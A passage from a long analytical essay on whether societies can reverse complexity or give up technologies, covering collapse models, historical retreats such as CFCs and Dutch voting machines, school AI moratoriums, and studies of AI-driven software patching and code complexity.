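Suppose two rival states each spend 10 on their armies. If both cut their spending to 4, they are as safe as before and each saves 6. If only one cuts, it saves 6 but loses territory worth 20. Neither will cut alone, although both would gain from an agreement. To cut safely, each needs a way to check that the other has cut too. Unlike the loss of skills, this obstacle need not make stepping back more costly over time.

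Tainter uses competition to explain why the Maya cities collapsed within a few decades of one another, as did the Mycenaean states of Bronze Age Greece. In his view, no state in either group could drop out of the competition without falling to a neighbour, so they all kept spending until they were exhausted together. The timing alone does not establish this explanation, because a drought or a failure of trade across the whole region could have had the same effect.

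He also thinks competition left discontented peasants with little to gain by withdrawing support from their regime, because a similar one would take over if it fell. In Europe, he suggests, they demanded a larger share in government instead.

In 1988 Tainter argued that no modern nation could collapse alone. If its government failed, a neighbour would absorb it, a powerful state or an international lender would rescue it, or its own people would keep paying for it. Three years later the government of Somalia fell, and no other state absorbed the country. Binding guarantees between rivals are possible, though Tainter thought them unrealistic. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors check. The treaty ended in 2019, so such guarantees may not last.

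Competition can also favor simpler societies. Tainter himself suggests that an old state with many costly institutions may lose to simpler peoples who spend on little except war. Rivals prevent a state from simplifying when complexity makes it stronger, but they can force it to simplify when complexity has become a burden, as competitors did with the businesses that simplified their management.

### Models in which a society cannot go back

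Researchers have tried to show with equations that a society cannot return to earlier prosperity by cutting its bureaucracy. Ugo Bardi, Sara Falsini and Ilaria Perissi built such a model in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*. It tracks *stocks*, which are quantities that accumulate or run down, and the *flows* between them. The simplest version has two stocks, natural resources and the economy, and one can write it as:

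*change in resources = −a × resources × economy*

*change in economy = a × resources × economy − b × economy*

The term *a × resources × economy* is production, which turns resources into economic capital, and *b × economy* is the wear and tear on that capital. The economy grows while resources are above *b/a* and shrinks once they fall below it.

Suppose the economy starts very small and peaks when half the resources are gone. On the way up, it passes a certain size when 80 per cent of the resources remain. When it has shrunk back to that size, only about 29 per cent remain, and it produces little more than a third as much. This difference in production between growth and decline, at the same size, is called hysteresis.

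The full model has four stocks, in order: resources, economy, bureaucracy and pollution. Bureaucracy includes the army, the court and the priesthood. It grows by drawing on the economy, but it also multiplies production by (1 + bureaucracy), so it helps at first and becomes a burden later. The researchers plotted production against the size of the bureaucracy and again found a loop. They conclude that halving the cost of bureaucracy during the decline would not bring back the conditions of the growth phase.

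This conclusion follows from the depletion of resources. The loop also appears in the version with two stocks, which has no separate bureaucracy. The researchers did not compare runs with and without a deliberate cut to the bureaucracy. In their plots, it shrinks because the economy that supports it is shrinking. The model therefore does not show whether a government could make the decline slower or easier to bear by cutting the bureaucracy.

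*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* presents these results as support for Tainter, but decline has a different cause in the model. Complexity shrinks there because resources run down, whereas in Tainter's theory the returns on complexity could diminish even with a steady supply of energy. This difference affects how to explain the debasement of the denarius, which Tainter blames on the cost of running the state. Bardi and his colleagues point out that Tainter never mentions the depletion of the Spanish silver and gold mines in his 1988 book, though it could also have left Rome short of coin. They admit that the evidence for depletion is incomplete.

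Loops also appear in data on American whaling from 1820 to 1880 and on Japanese fishing from 1962 to 2000. Both are examples of depletion. Once whales are scarce, a fleet that returns to its earlier size catches fewer than it used to. The remedy is to let the whales recover, and reorganising the fleet would not help.

Much of the result depends on whether resources are assumed to renew themselves. If they do not, everything that depends on them must eventually disappear, whatever people do about their bureaucracy. If they do, the model society moves through repeated cycles and can return to earlier conditions. The model also leaves out planning. According to the paper, only "intelligent control" could prevent overexploitation, and the model includes none. The paper's claim that past societies rarely or never used such control is a historical judgement that the model does not test.

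Schunck and colleagues made a model closer to Tainter's theory, because its resources fluctuate but never run down. The model society has 400 members, all labourers at first, with links between some of them. When a bad year leaves too little energy per head, the society makes one labourer an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but the labourers linked to them work more efficiently. In a normal year, *N* labourers produce *N* units of energy without an administrator and *N* to the power of 1.05 units with one.

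If a single administrator could coordinate the other 399 members, the society would produce about 538 units, compared with 400 without any administrators. With 200 administrators and 200 coordinated labourers, it would produce only about 261. By then each new appointment reduces output, which leads to more shortages and more appointments. The society collapses when everyone is an administrator.

In the basic version of their model, Schunck and colleagues also assumed that no administrator ever returns to labour. They justify this by citing research that people's social position more often stays the same or rises than falls, but that research is about individuals and does not show that a government cannot close an office. The model society responds to every shortage by appointing another administrator, even when this makes the shortage worse. If it could dismiss administrators whenever doing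 so raised output, it would break this spiral.

They did test a weaker change, in which each member has a 0.275 per cent chance of switching roles at every step, so about one of the 400 members switches each time. The switches are random and go both ways, but when 300 members are administrators, about three of them become labourers for every labourer who becomes an administrator. Even this unplanned movement allowed the society to survive for longer.

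## Whether people can give up a technology once they depend on it

The idea that additions are hard to reverse also needs testing against what people have done with real technologies, because equations can be written so that nobody steps back. Some writers go much further than Tainter and hold that technology as a whole moves in only one direction. If they are right, people can stop relying on what they have built only when their society collapses.

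### Technology as a one-way process

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul stated as a law that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. By *technique* he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including administration, law and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that each invention prompts others in different fields, as the internal combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. He compared the process to counting, because one can always add 1. "Arrest and retreat only occur when an entire society collapses", he wrote, which is close to the claim that complexity falls only by collapse.

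Ellul argues that people no longer really choose between methods. Once they have measured two methods and found one more efficient, preferring it is no more a matter of taste than judging 4 to be larger than 3. A group that refuses the more efficient method loses to groups that accept it, so Ellul's explanation, like Tainter's, relies partly on competition.

Ellul bases the law on "the whole of history" but does not examine cases in which people gave something up. Some of his own examples fit it badly. He reports that companies bought patents to keep new machines out of use, and that in 1933 buyers bought and destroyed working machines from England's largest glass factory. He takes this to show that capitalism cannot keep pace with technique and will give way to it. When managers drop a high-output system for a steadier one, he counts the change as an improvement in method. By that standard,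 hardly any retreat could count against the law, since people who give something up usually think the alternative is better in some respect.

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who murdered three people with bombs, described the process in more detail in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, written under the name FC (1995). He argues that a new technology usually arrives as an option and looks attractive when considered alone. Individuals come to depend on it, and then society rearranges itself around it. His example, like Illich's, is the car, which reshaped cities until most people could hardly manage without one. He adds that technologies depend on one another, so a country cannot keep modern medicine without the chemistry, computing and wealth it requires. He concludes that people who depend on an innovation will never manage without it afterwards, unless a more advanced one takes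 its place or they overthrow the whole system.

Kaczynski's account of the car is sound, but his conclusion goes further than his argument supports. He writes that people *usually* become dependent on an innovation, and then that they can *never* do without it. Dependence makes a technology hard to give up, but how hard varies from one technology to another. Technologies also depend on each other less than he suggests. Medicine needs a chemical industry, but not every chemical the industry makes.

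Kaczynski argues more convincingly that bans don't last, because laws change while the knowledge of how to do the forbidden thing remains, so sooner or later someone will use it. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is only about 36 per cent. But legislators sometimes restore a ban after it lapses, which this calculation leaves out.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul's description of dependence seriously but did not accept that people could do nothing about it. He suggested that they might disconnect or dismantle chosen systems, without endangering anyone, to learn what they relied on and what they could do instead. He called this *epistemological luddism*, "luddism" after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and "epistemological" because its purpose was knowledge. In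 *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, Bennett calls it Winner's radical proposal. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads it more mildly, as a thought experiment rather than a proposal to actually dismantle infrastructure.

Disconnecting a system would teach people more than imagining its loss. A hospital that works from paper for a day finds out which records its staff cannot locate. But a one-day test may hide the worst effects, because supplies do not have time to run out, or it may overstate the difficulty, because staff do not have time to get better at working without the system.

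Ellul applied his law only to techniques as a whole and accepted that any particular one may run into limits. The total number of technologies can grow even while a society gives some up. Suppose a society uses 1,000 technologies, and each year it drops 20 and adds 30. After ten years it has given up 200 technologies and uses 1,100. One clear example is enough to refute the claim that no technology is ever given up, but such examples can't show whether the total ever falls. Testing that requires a way to count technologies, and Ellul offers none. People who want to stop using a particular technology only need to know whether they can give up that one.

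### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous example of a society giving up a technology is largely a myth. It comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. The Japanese acquired European-style guns in 1543, copied and improved them, and were winning battles with them by 1575. By Perrin's account, they went back to the sword after 1637 for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin also thought it proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. The historian Richard Watt, in *A Giant Step Back* (1979), liked the book but could not see how the episode proved that.

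Historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up guns. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects their evidence, much of it from surveys that local lords made of the guns in their villages. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off the crops. After a great uprising in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the next year.

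The Japanese did largely stop shooting at one another. The government threatened to destroy any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water, and villages decided who could be trusted with a gun. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would fire on the other. When peasants took guns to a protest, they used them to signal. Japan's strict modern gun laws date from the American-led occupation after 1945.

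Japan also stopped developing guns. The gunsmiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by the end of the century. Flintlocks, which fire without a lit cord, reached Japan in 1643 but never came into general use. Peace may explain this, since nobody needed better weapons. Alexander Astroth, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), argues instead that the Tokugawa government deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. The government did control the gunsmiths' orders, so policy probably played some part.

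Warriors and farmers in Tokugawa Japan kept their guns, and the main thing they gave up was the arms race. This was possible because the government had subdued its rivals at home and limited contact with those abroad. It made lords spend long periods in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, which left them little money or freedom to rearm. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few years the government and the lords' domains were buying modern weapons. Japan's experience supports the view that competition keeps societies from stepping back from a technology, because its restraint lasted only while competition was absent.

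### Refrigerants and reactors

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a much clearer example. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans and foams and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when makers could already switch to pumps or other gases. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped researching substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed when new rules began to look likely.

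In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, then tightened the terms as substitutes appeared. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Hundreds of millions of households depended on refrigerators, but few cared whether those refrigerators used CFCs.

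The treaty also addressed competition between countries. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Some producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. A United Nations assessment of 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the treaty. It projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover to its 1980 state by about 2066.

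None of this made society simpler. Governments now license refrigerants and monitor the atmosphere for them, and technicians need training to recover old gas. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

Germany's retreat from nuclear power took longer and did more damage. In 2000 the government agreed with the power companies to close the reactors gradually. In 2010, when the reactors supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity, a different government extended their operating lives. It reversed that decision a few months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Eight reactors shut in 2011 and the last three in April 2023.

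Germany could replace its nuclear electricity because it had coal plants, fast-growing wind and solar power, and connections to its neighbours' grids. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that coal and imports made up most of the output lost through the closures after Fukushima, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths due to air pollution. Whether the policy was worthwhile depends on how one values the reduced risk of an accident and the nuclear waste avoided, though the three economists think only a large overestimate of the risk could justify it.

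Germany's nuclear phase-out still succeeded as a retreat, since the reactors closed and the country kept its electricity supply. France and other neighbours kept their reactors. This put Germany under some economic pressure but no military threat, and it also gave Germany somewhere to buy power. Returning to nuclear power would now be difficult because operators have been dismantling the plants. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

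### Voting machines and the return of the pencil

The Netherlands gave up electronic voting machines after most voters had come to use them. In 2006 Dutch voters cast about 90 per cent of their votes on machines that kept no paper record. That October a campaign group led by the computer expert Rop Gonggrijp showed on television that someone with brief access to a machine could replace its program and change the results almost undetectably. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided the next year to go back to paper ballots and red pencils.

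Germany stopped using electronic voting machines after its constitutional court ruled in 2009 that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without technical expertise. In the United States, Virginia withdrew approval from its paperless touchscreen voting machines in September 2017, two months before an election for governor, and the affected counties switched to paper ballots in time. Most American counties still count by machine, but officials can recount the paper ballots by hand if they doubt the result.

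These returns to paper voting were quick because people could still use the old method. Many voters and poll workers had used paper before, and anyone can learn to mark a ballot in a minute. Competition was not an obstacle either, because Brazil and India gain no advantage over the Netherlands by voting electronically. The drawbacks for the Dutch are slower counts and more work on election night.

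Kaczynski thought people could give up a technology they depend on only by replacing it with a more advanced one. The Dutch went back from voting computers to pencils, which directly contradicts this. But voting is an easy case, because elections happen only every year or two and a country can accept some inconvenience on those days.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Farmers depend on fertiliser every season, and Sri Lanka tried to stop using the synthetic kind almost overnight. In his 2019 presidential campaign, Gotabaya Rajapaksa promised to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In the spring of 2021, with foreign currency running short, his government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides.

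About nine in ten farmers used chemical fertiliser. In a survey that summer by Verité Research, a think tank in Colombo, nearly two-thirds supported the aim of going organic, but most of those supporters said they would need more than a year. The country did not produce enough compost or manure to replace the fertiliser it had imported. It ordered organic fertiliser from China, but officials turned the shipment away after tests found harmful bacteria. The government still paid the supplier $6.9 million.

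Sri Lanka's rice harvest fell from about 5.1 million tonnes in 2021 to about 3.4 million in 2022. Farmers planted a similar area in both years, so the yield per hectare dropped by about a third. The country had been growing nearly all its own rice and now had to import it. Tea output, a major source of the foreign currency the ban was meant to save, fell by about 16 per cent.

The government reversed the policy before the worst of these harvests came in. It relaxed the rules for some crops in October 2021 and dropped the ban in late November, about seven months after announcing it. That was too late for the main rice crop, which farmers had already sown. The ban caused only part of the decline. World fertiliser prices also rose sharply in 2022, and Sri Lanka had run out of money to buy fertiliser or fuel. Production recovered to about 4.5 million tonnes in 2023.

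The government easily stopped the supply of fertiliser because nearly all of it came through the ports. The policy failed because plants need nitrogen and farmers had no other source of it at that scale. A ten-year transition would have given farmers time to plant more legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, and to learn different methods. It might still have lowered yields, but the government would have seen the losses on a few farms first.

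### The hard case of synthetic nitrogen

If the whole world gave up synthetic fertiliser, the results would be far worse than they were in Sri Lanka. Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops cannot use nitrogen in that form. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of almost all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. The German company BASF opened the first commercial ammonia plant in 1913.

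Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that synthetic nitrogen fed about 40 per cent of humanity. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) put the share at 48 per cent. The claim that synthetic nitrogen feeds "half the world" generally rests on such estimates. Applied to the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the two shares come to about 3.3 billion and 4 billion people.

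Researchers estimate such figures by asking how many people the world's farms could feed without synthetic nitrogen if diets stayed the same. The figures are not forecasts of deaths, because diets could change. Much of the harvest goes to animals, and the same fields would feed more people if people ate less meat. In *Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability* (2021), Pietro Barbieri and colleagues modelled a world that farmed without synthetic nitrogen and found that it would produce 36 per cent less food. They thought 40 to 60 per cent of farmland could become organic if people changed their diets and farmers changed how they feed livestock.

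Synthetic nitrogen also meets the strict definition of dependence, because a world that suddenly lost it would have billions more people than it could feed. As in the valley with the canals, even a perfectly organised return to the farming of 1900 would take generations. Sri Lanka could import the food it failed to grow, but the world as a whole would have nowhere to import it from.

People can use less nitrogen fertiliser, though. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and much of the rest pollutes air and water. Between 2005 and 2015, Zhenling Cui and colleagues ran a campaign in China that gave nearly 21 million smallholders advice suited to their local conditions. Yields of maize, rice and wheat rose by about 11 per cent, while nitrogen use fell by 15 to 18 per cent. Farmers can cut waste without reducing the nitrogen that crops receive, but further cuts would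 leave people with less food unless diets changed or nitrogen came from another source.

Ellul and Kaczynski are closest to being right about technologies like synthetic fertiliser. Another method might eventually replace the ammonia plants, and companies are already building plants that use hydrogen made with renewable electricity instead of natural gas. But either change would leave people just as dependent on the fertiliser.

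### Schools that withdrew generative AI

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States tried to step back at a much earlier stage. New York announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, for students from nursery classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when most are 13. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) gives the number of students affected as nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of enrolment. Los Angeles blocked the tools on district-provided laptops and tablets for all its students, an estimated 378,000.

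New York made several exceptions. Students with disabilities, those learning English and those on career courses such as computer science can still use some tools, and up to 50,000 high school students can take part in supervised trials. Most of the trials have tight limits, such as 15 minutes a week with a program for close reading. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons. A group of students, parents, educators and others will study the effects and recommend what to do next.

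Both districts had blocked AI before, Los Angeles by banning ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York by doing the same in January 2023, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" its potential, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Students could hardly have become dependent on ChatGPT in those few months; the administrators had changed their minds about whether they wanted it.

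The substitute here is teaching without generative AI, which schools still know how to do. ChatGPT was less than four years old when the moratoriums began, so most teachers had trained and worked without it, and eighth-graders had done several years of school before it existed. If the districts had waited another ten years, many of their teachers would have used AI in their own schooling.

Enforcement is much harder than it was in Sri Lanka. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that Los Angeles has no way to stop students doing schoolwork with AI on their own devices unless they sign in with a district account. AI is also spreading into other tools, and Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, told Klein (2026) in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that it is "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software. Google puts an AI summary above its search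 results by default, and translation programs and presentation software also use generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them.

That difficulty grows with time, for reasons that have little to do with skill. A school can block a chatbot by adding its address to a list. Once the same technology is part of the search engine, the word processor and the reading aid, the school has to give those up as well or persuade their makers to offer versions without it. Two districts with nearly a million affected students may be large enough customers to persuade them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that favours caution about AI, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

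Pressure from rivals is mild. The head of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, praised the policy but asked for high school students to have more access to prepare them for work. But Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries to lift its restrictions, because parents and teachers have formed groups to defend them. No such groups opposed such a move in 2023.

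It is too early to call these retreats successes or failures. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles school board's committee on AI, told Dale that she did not necessarily expect the pause to be permanent. It would be evidence of a ratchet if the districts concluded that students learn better without AI but still could not keep it out. Lifting the bans after a year because the evidence favours AI would not show that the districts were trapped.

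### What separates successful retreats from failed ones

| What people tried to give up | Other ways to meet the need | Pressure from rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in war (Japan) | Peace under one government | Suppressed at home, distant abroad | Lasted about two centuries, though people kept their guns |
| CFCs | New refrigerants, developed during the phase-out | Treaty with trade limits and payments | Nearly complete |
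| Nuclear power (Germany) | Coal, renewables, imports | Economic only | Complete, with more air pollution |
| Paperless voting machines | Paper ballots | None | Complete in the Netherlands and Germany |
| Synthetic fertiliser (Sri Lanka) | Too little compost and manure | Economic only | Abandoned after seven months |
| Generative AI in schools | Ordinary teaching | Mild | Undecided |

The clearest difference between these cases is whether people could meet the same need another way by the time they lost the technology. Refrigerator makers, German power companies and Dutch voters could, but Sri Lankan farmers could not. The substitute does not have to exist when people decide to give up the technology. Much of the work on new refrigerants came after the first rules on CFCs, because companies then knew they would have customers.

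A fast retreat from a technology can be as safe as a slow one if a substitute is ready. The Netherlands and Virginia changed their voting systems within months without harm because they could use paper ballots instead. Replacing CFCs took longer because chemists had to develop and test new gases. A government can set a sensible deadline only if it knows how long the substitute will take. Sri Lanka's government had instead replaced a ten-year plan with an immediate ban.

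A technology is harder to give up when doing so would leave a country weaker than its rivals. Electronic voting gave no country an advantage over another, so rivalry didn't stop countries from abandoning it. With CFCs, companies could have gained by selling them cheaply after others had stopped, so the Montreal Protocol needed limits on trade and scientists who could detect cheating from air samples. Japan's restraint with guns depended on keeping rivals away, and it ended after they arrived.

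Whether people can give up a technology depends less on how many of them rely on it than on how badly they need it and how quickly a shortage would hurt them. Far more people relied on CFCs than on Sri Lanka's fertiliser, but a household loses nothing when its refrigerator uses a different gas, while a farmer without nitrogen loses a third of the crop within a season. When the harm would be that fast and severe, people need to try the change on a small scale first, and they may be able to give up only some of their synthetic nitrogen.

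Six cases are not enough to show how often retreats succeed. These are well known partly because they were dramatic, while people have dropped many minor technologies without anyone recording it. In every completed retreat, the skills behind the alternative had also survived, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when those skills have died out.

### Whether replacement counts as retreat

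As defined here, giving up a technology in use is a retreat even if something replaces it. Someone could object that most of these people did not retreat, because they exchanged one technology for another, and Kaczynski anticipates this objection by making an exception for more advanced replacements. The world did retreat from CFCs, which mattered because they damaged the ozone layer. But it kept refrigeration, and its dependence on cold storage has probably grown since.

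Whether a replacement is enough therefore depends on what people wanted to escape. Replacing a particular gas or machine solves the problem if that gas or machine causes the harm, but not if the harm comes from relying on the service it provides. The world's population needs more nitrogen than unaided soil can supply, so a new way of supplying it would leave people just as dependent. Similarly, if a school replaced one company's chatbot with another's, its students would be no better at writing without help.

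## Whether AI adds complexity or removes it

AI makes it easier both to build systems and to dismantle them. A bank can use it to write another program, or to work out what a forty-year-old program does so that the bank can switch that program off. If Tainter is right that people tend to solve problems by adding complexity, they will mostly use AI to add more. But AI might also make it easier to go back, which would weaken the premise that additions are hard to reverse.

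### The outages of November 2026

By autumn 2026, American banks and government agencies were using AI models to search their own software for security flaws, and the models found them much faster than people had. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026).

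Bank of America had 3,000 staff and 1,000 newly hired contractors working on software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Attackers had similar models, so organisations hurried to install patches before anyone could exploit the flaws.

Several large systems failed within a week, starting on 12 November. According to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun, Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) privately told members of Congress that rushed patches had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages at the NSA and banks to botched patches. Both accounts are second-hand, and they cover only some of the failures.

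| System | What happened | Evidence that patches for AI-found flaws caused it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its internal network for classified information went down | Moderate: Warner's office and the Sun's sources agree |
| JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo | Services failed, and Chase customers had trouble reaching their money | Moderate for the banks as a group, with no public detail on each one |
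| Microsoft 365 | Millions of people had trouble with email | Weak: most affected organisations blamed failed upgrades, which need not have been security patches |
| Federal Aviation Administration | It halted flights nationwide | Weak, for the same reason |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay failed | Weak, for the same reason |

*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports a system failure at United Airlines, but gives no specific evidence that a patch caused it. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. He blamed new technology running on very old computer systems.

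Administration officials also said the outages were not connected. That is compatible with the account given to Congress, because organisations that each patched too fast would fail separately for the same reason. Some of the clustering may also be chance. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites the journalist John Herrman, who thinks the clustering was probably a "lumpy coincidence" but expects such outages to become routine.

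If patches did bring down the NSA and bank systems, the episode resembles what Arthur described in jet engines, where solving one problem created the next. AI sped up finding flaws but not testing patches, much as it speeds up analysis in science more than experiments. Organisations then had more patches than they could test, and hired more people to deal with them.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance gave Forlini a more hopeful view. The flaws were in the software before AI found them, so he expects patching to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. He compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse.

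Whether patching declines depends on how many new flaws the patches introduce. Suppose a company's software has 10,000 flaws, and each patch fixes one but introduces *r* new ones on average. Fixing them all takes 10,000/(1 − *r*) patches, which is about 11,100 if *r* is 0.1 and 20,000 if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, the work never ends. If new code adds another 500 flaws a year and *r* is 0.1, the company will still need about 556 patches a year after clearing the backlog.

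Steinhauer could therefore be right about the peak even if patching settles well above its old level. Bank of America's workforce will be a better guide to lasting complexity than the outages. The added complexity will have been temporary if the bank lets its contractors go when the backlog shrinks, but if their work becomes a permanent department, the bank will have to keep paying for the new roles and rules.

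### What happens to software when AI writes it

The amount and complexity of new code that AI produces matter for more than security. In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of an IBM operating system, proposed that a program in use becomes more complex as people change it, unless someone works to prevent this. Lehman's law therefore allows complexity to fall. AI could speed up the changes, the work of simplifying the code, or both.

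*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened when programmers adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The study compared changes over time in 806 open-source projects that had added Cursor's configuration files between January 2024 and March 2025 with changes in 1,380 similar projects that had not. This *difference-in-differences* design removes trends that affect both groups, provided the two would have developed alike without Cursor.

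Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent on average and stayed high. *Cognitive complexity*, which scores how hard code is to follow by counting branches and loops and penalising nesting, rose by 42 per cent and also stayed high.

Much of that increase accompanied a large growth in the amount of code. In a second model, which tracked changes in size and complexity together, Cursor accounted for a rise in complexity of about 9 per cent beyond what one would expect from a project growing at the same pace.

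He and his colleagues also found that more complex projects later slowed down, which looks like Tainter's diminishing returns. But by their estimates, complexity would have to rise by about 300 per cent to cancel Cursor's effect on speed, far more than it did. They suspect that many programmers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Their data showed when a project adopted Cursor but not how much anyone used it afterwards.

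A follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), found similar results for complexity in 518 projects that had adopted *coding agents*, which can plan and make changes with little supervision. Complexity rose by 35 per cent where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool and by 43 per cent where programmers already used an AI editor. The second figure is less certain because complexity in those projects had begun to rise two months before they adopted agents. Only the first group gained much speed, with 36 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 3 per cent more in the second.

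Teams also differed widely around the average. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same projects according to whether they had files telling AI tools what rules and conventions to follow. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 27 per cent with such files and 53 per cent without them. The files may not be the cause of the smaller rise, because careful teams may be more likely both to write them and to keep their code tidy. The files also need maintenance, and in a separate sample of company projects, teams never updated 74 per cent of them.

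Laboratory tests can show what agents do without a human team. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models write programs and then extend them as the requirements changed. The researchers measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They gave each function a weight:

*weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)*

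Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. A function of 100 lines with 20 paths has a weight of 200. Ten functions of 25 lines with four paths each also have a combined weight of 200, so a program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50 per cent.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5 per cent. Human programmers' projects also deteriorated, but less often and by less. Asking the agents for cleaner code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline. Average erosion fell from 73 per cent with OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex to 49 per cent with GPT 5.5, but it did not fall across successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

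Scores like these matter only if complex code makes later work harder, and two studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about that. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task starting from either human-written or agent-written code, both of which passed the existing tests. The agents usually did worse with the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity did not explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better.

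*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 2,000 similar comparisons. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier changes instead of the developers'. But two-thirds of the programs they had changed already failed earlier tests. When the inherited code passed all those tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared. On this evidence, the disadvantage came from faulty code that nobody had repaired.

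The studies used different models, and Pan and colleagues' tasks were small, typically changing 17 lines of code. Patel and colleagues found their largest average gap in tasks that reorganised existing code, so agent-written code may cause little trouble until someone needs to restructure it. Neither study tested how well people could work on such code.

### Whether models still prefer to add

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the human habit of overlooking subtraction. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked several models to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height, using as few pieces as possible. Adding one brick and removing one were equally good answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 trials and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76 per cent of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98 per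 cent of the time. The models' preferences also varied with the task.

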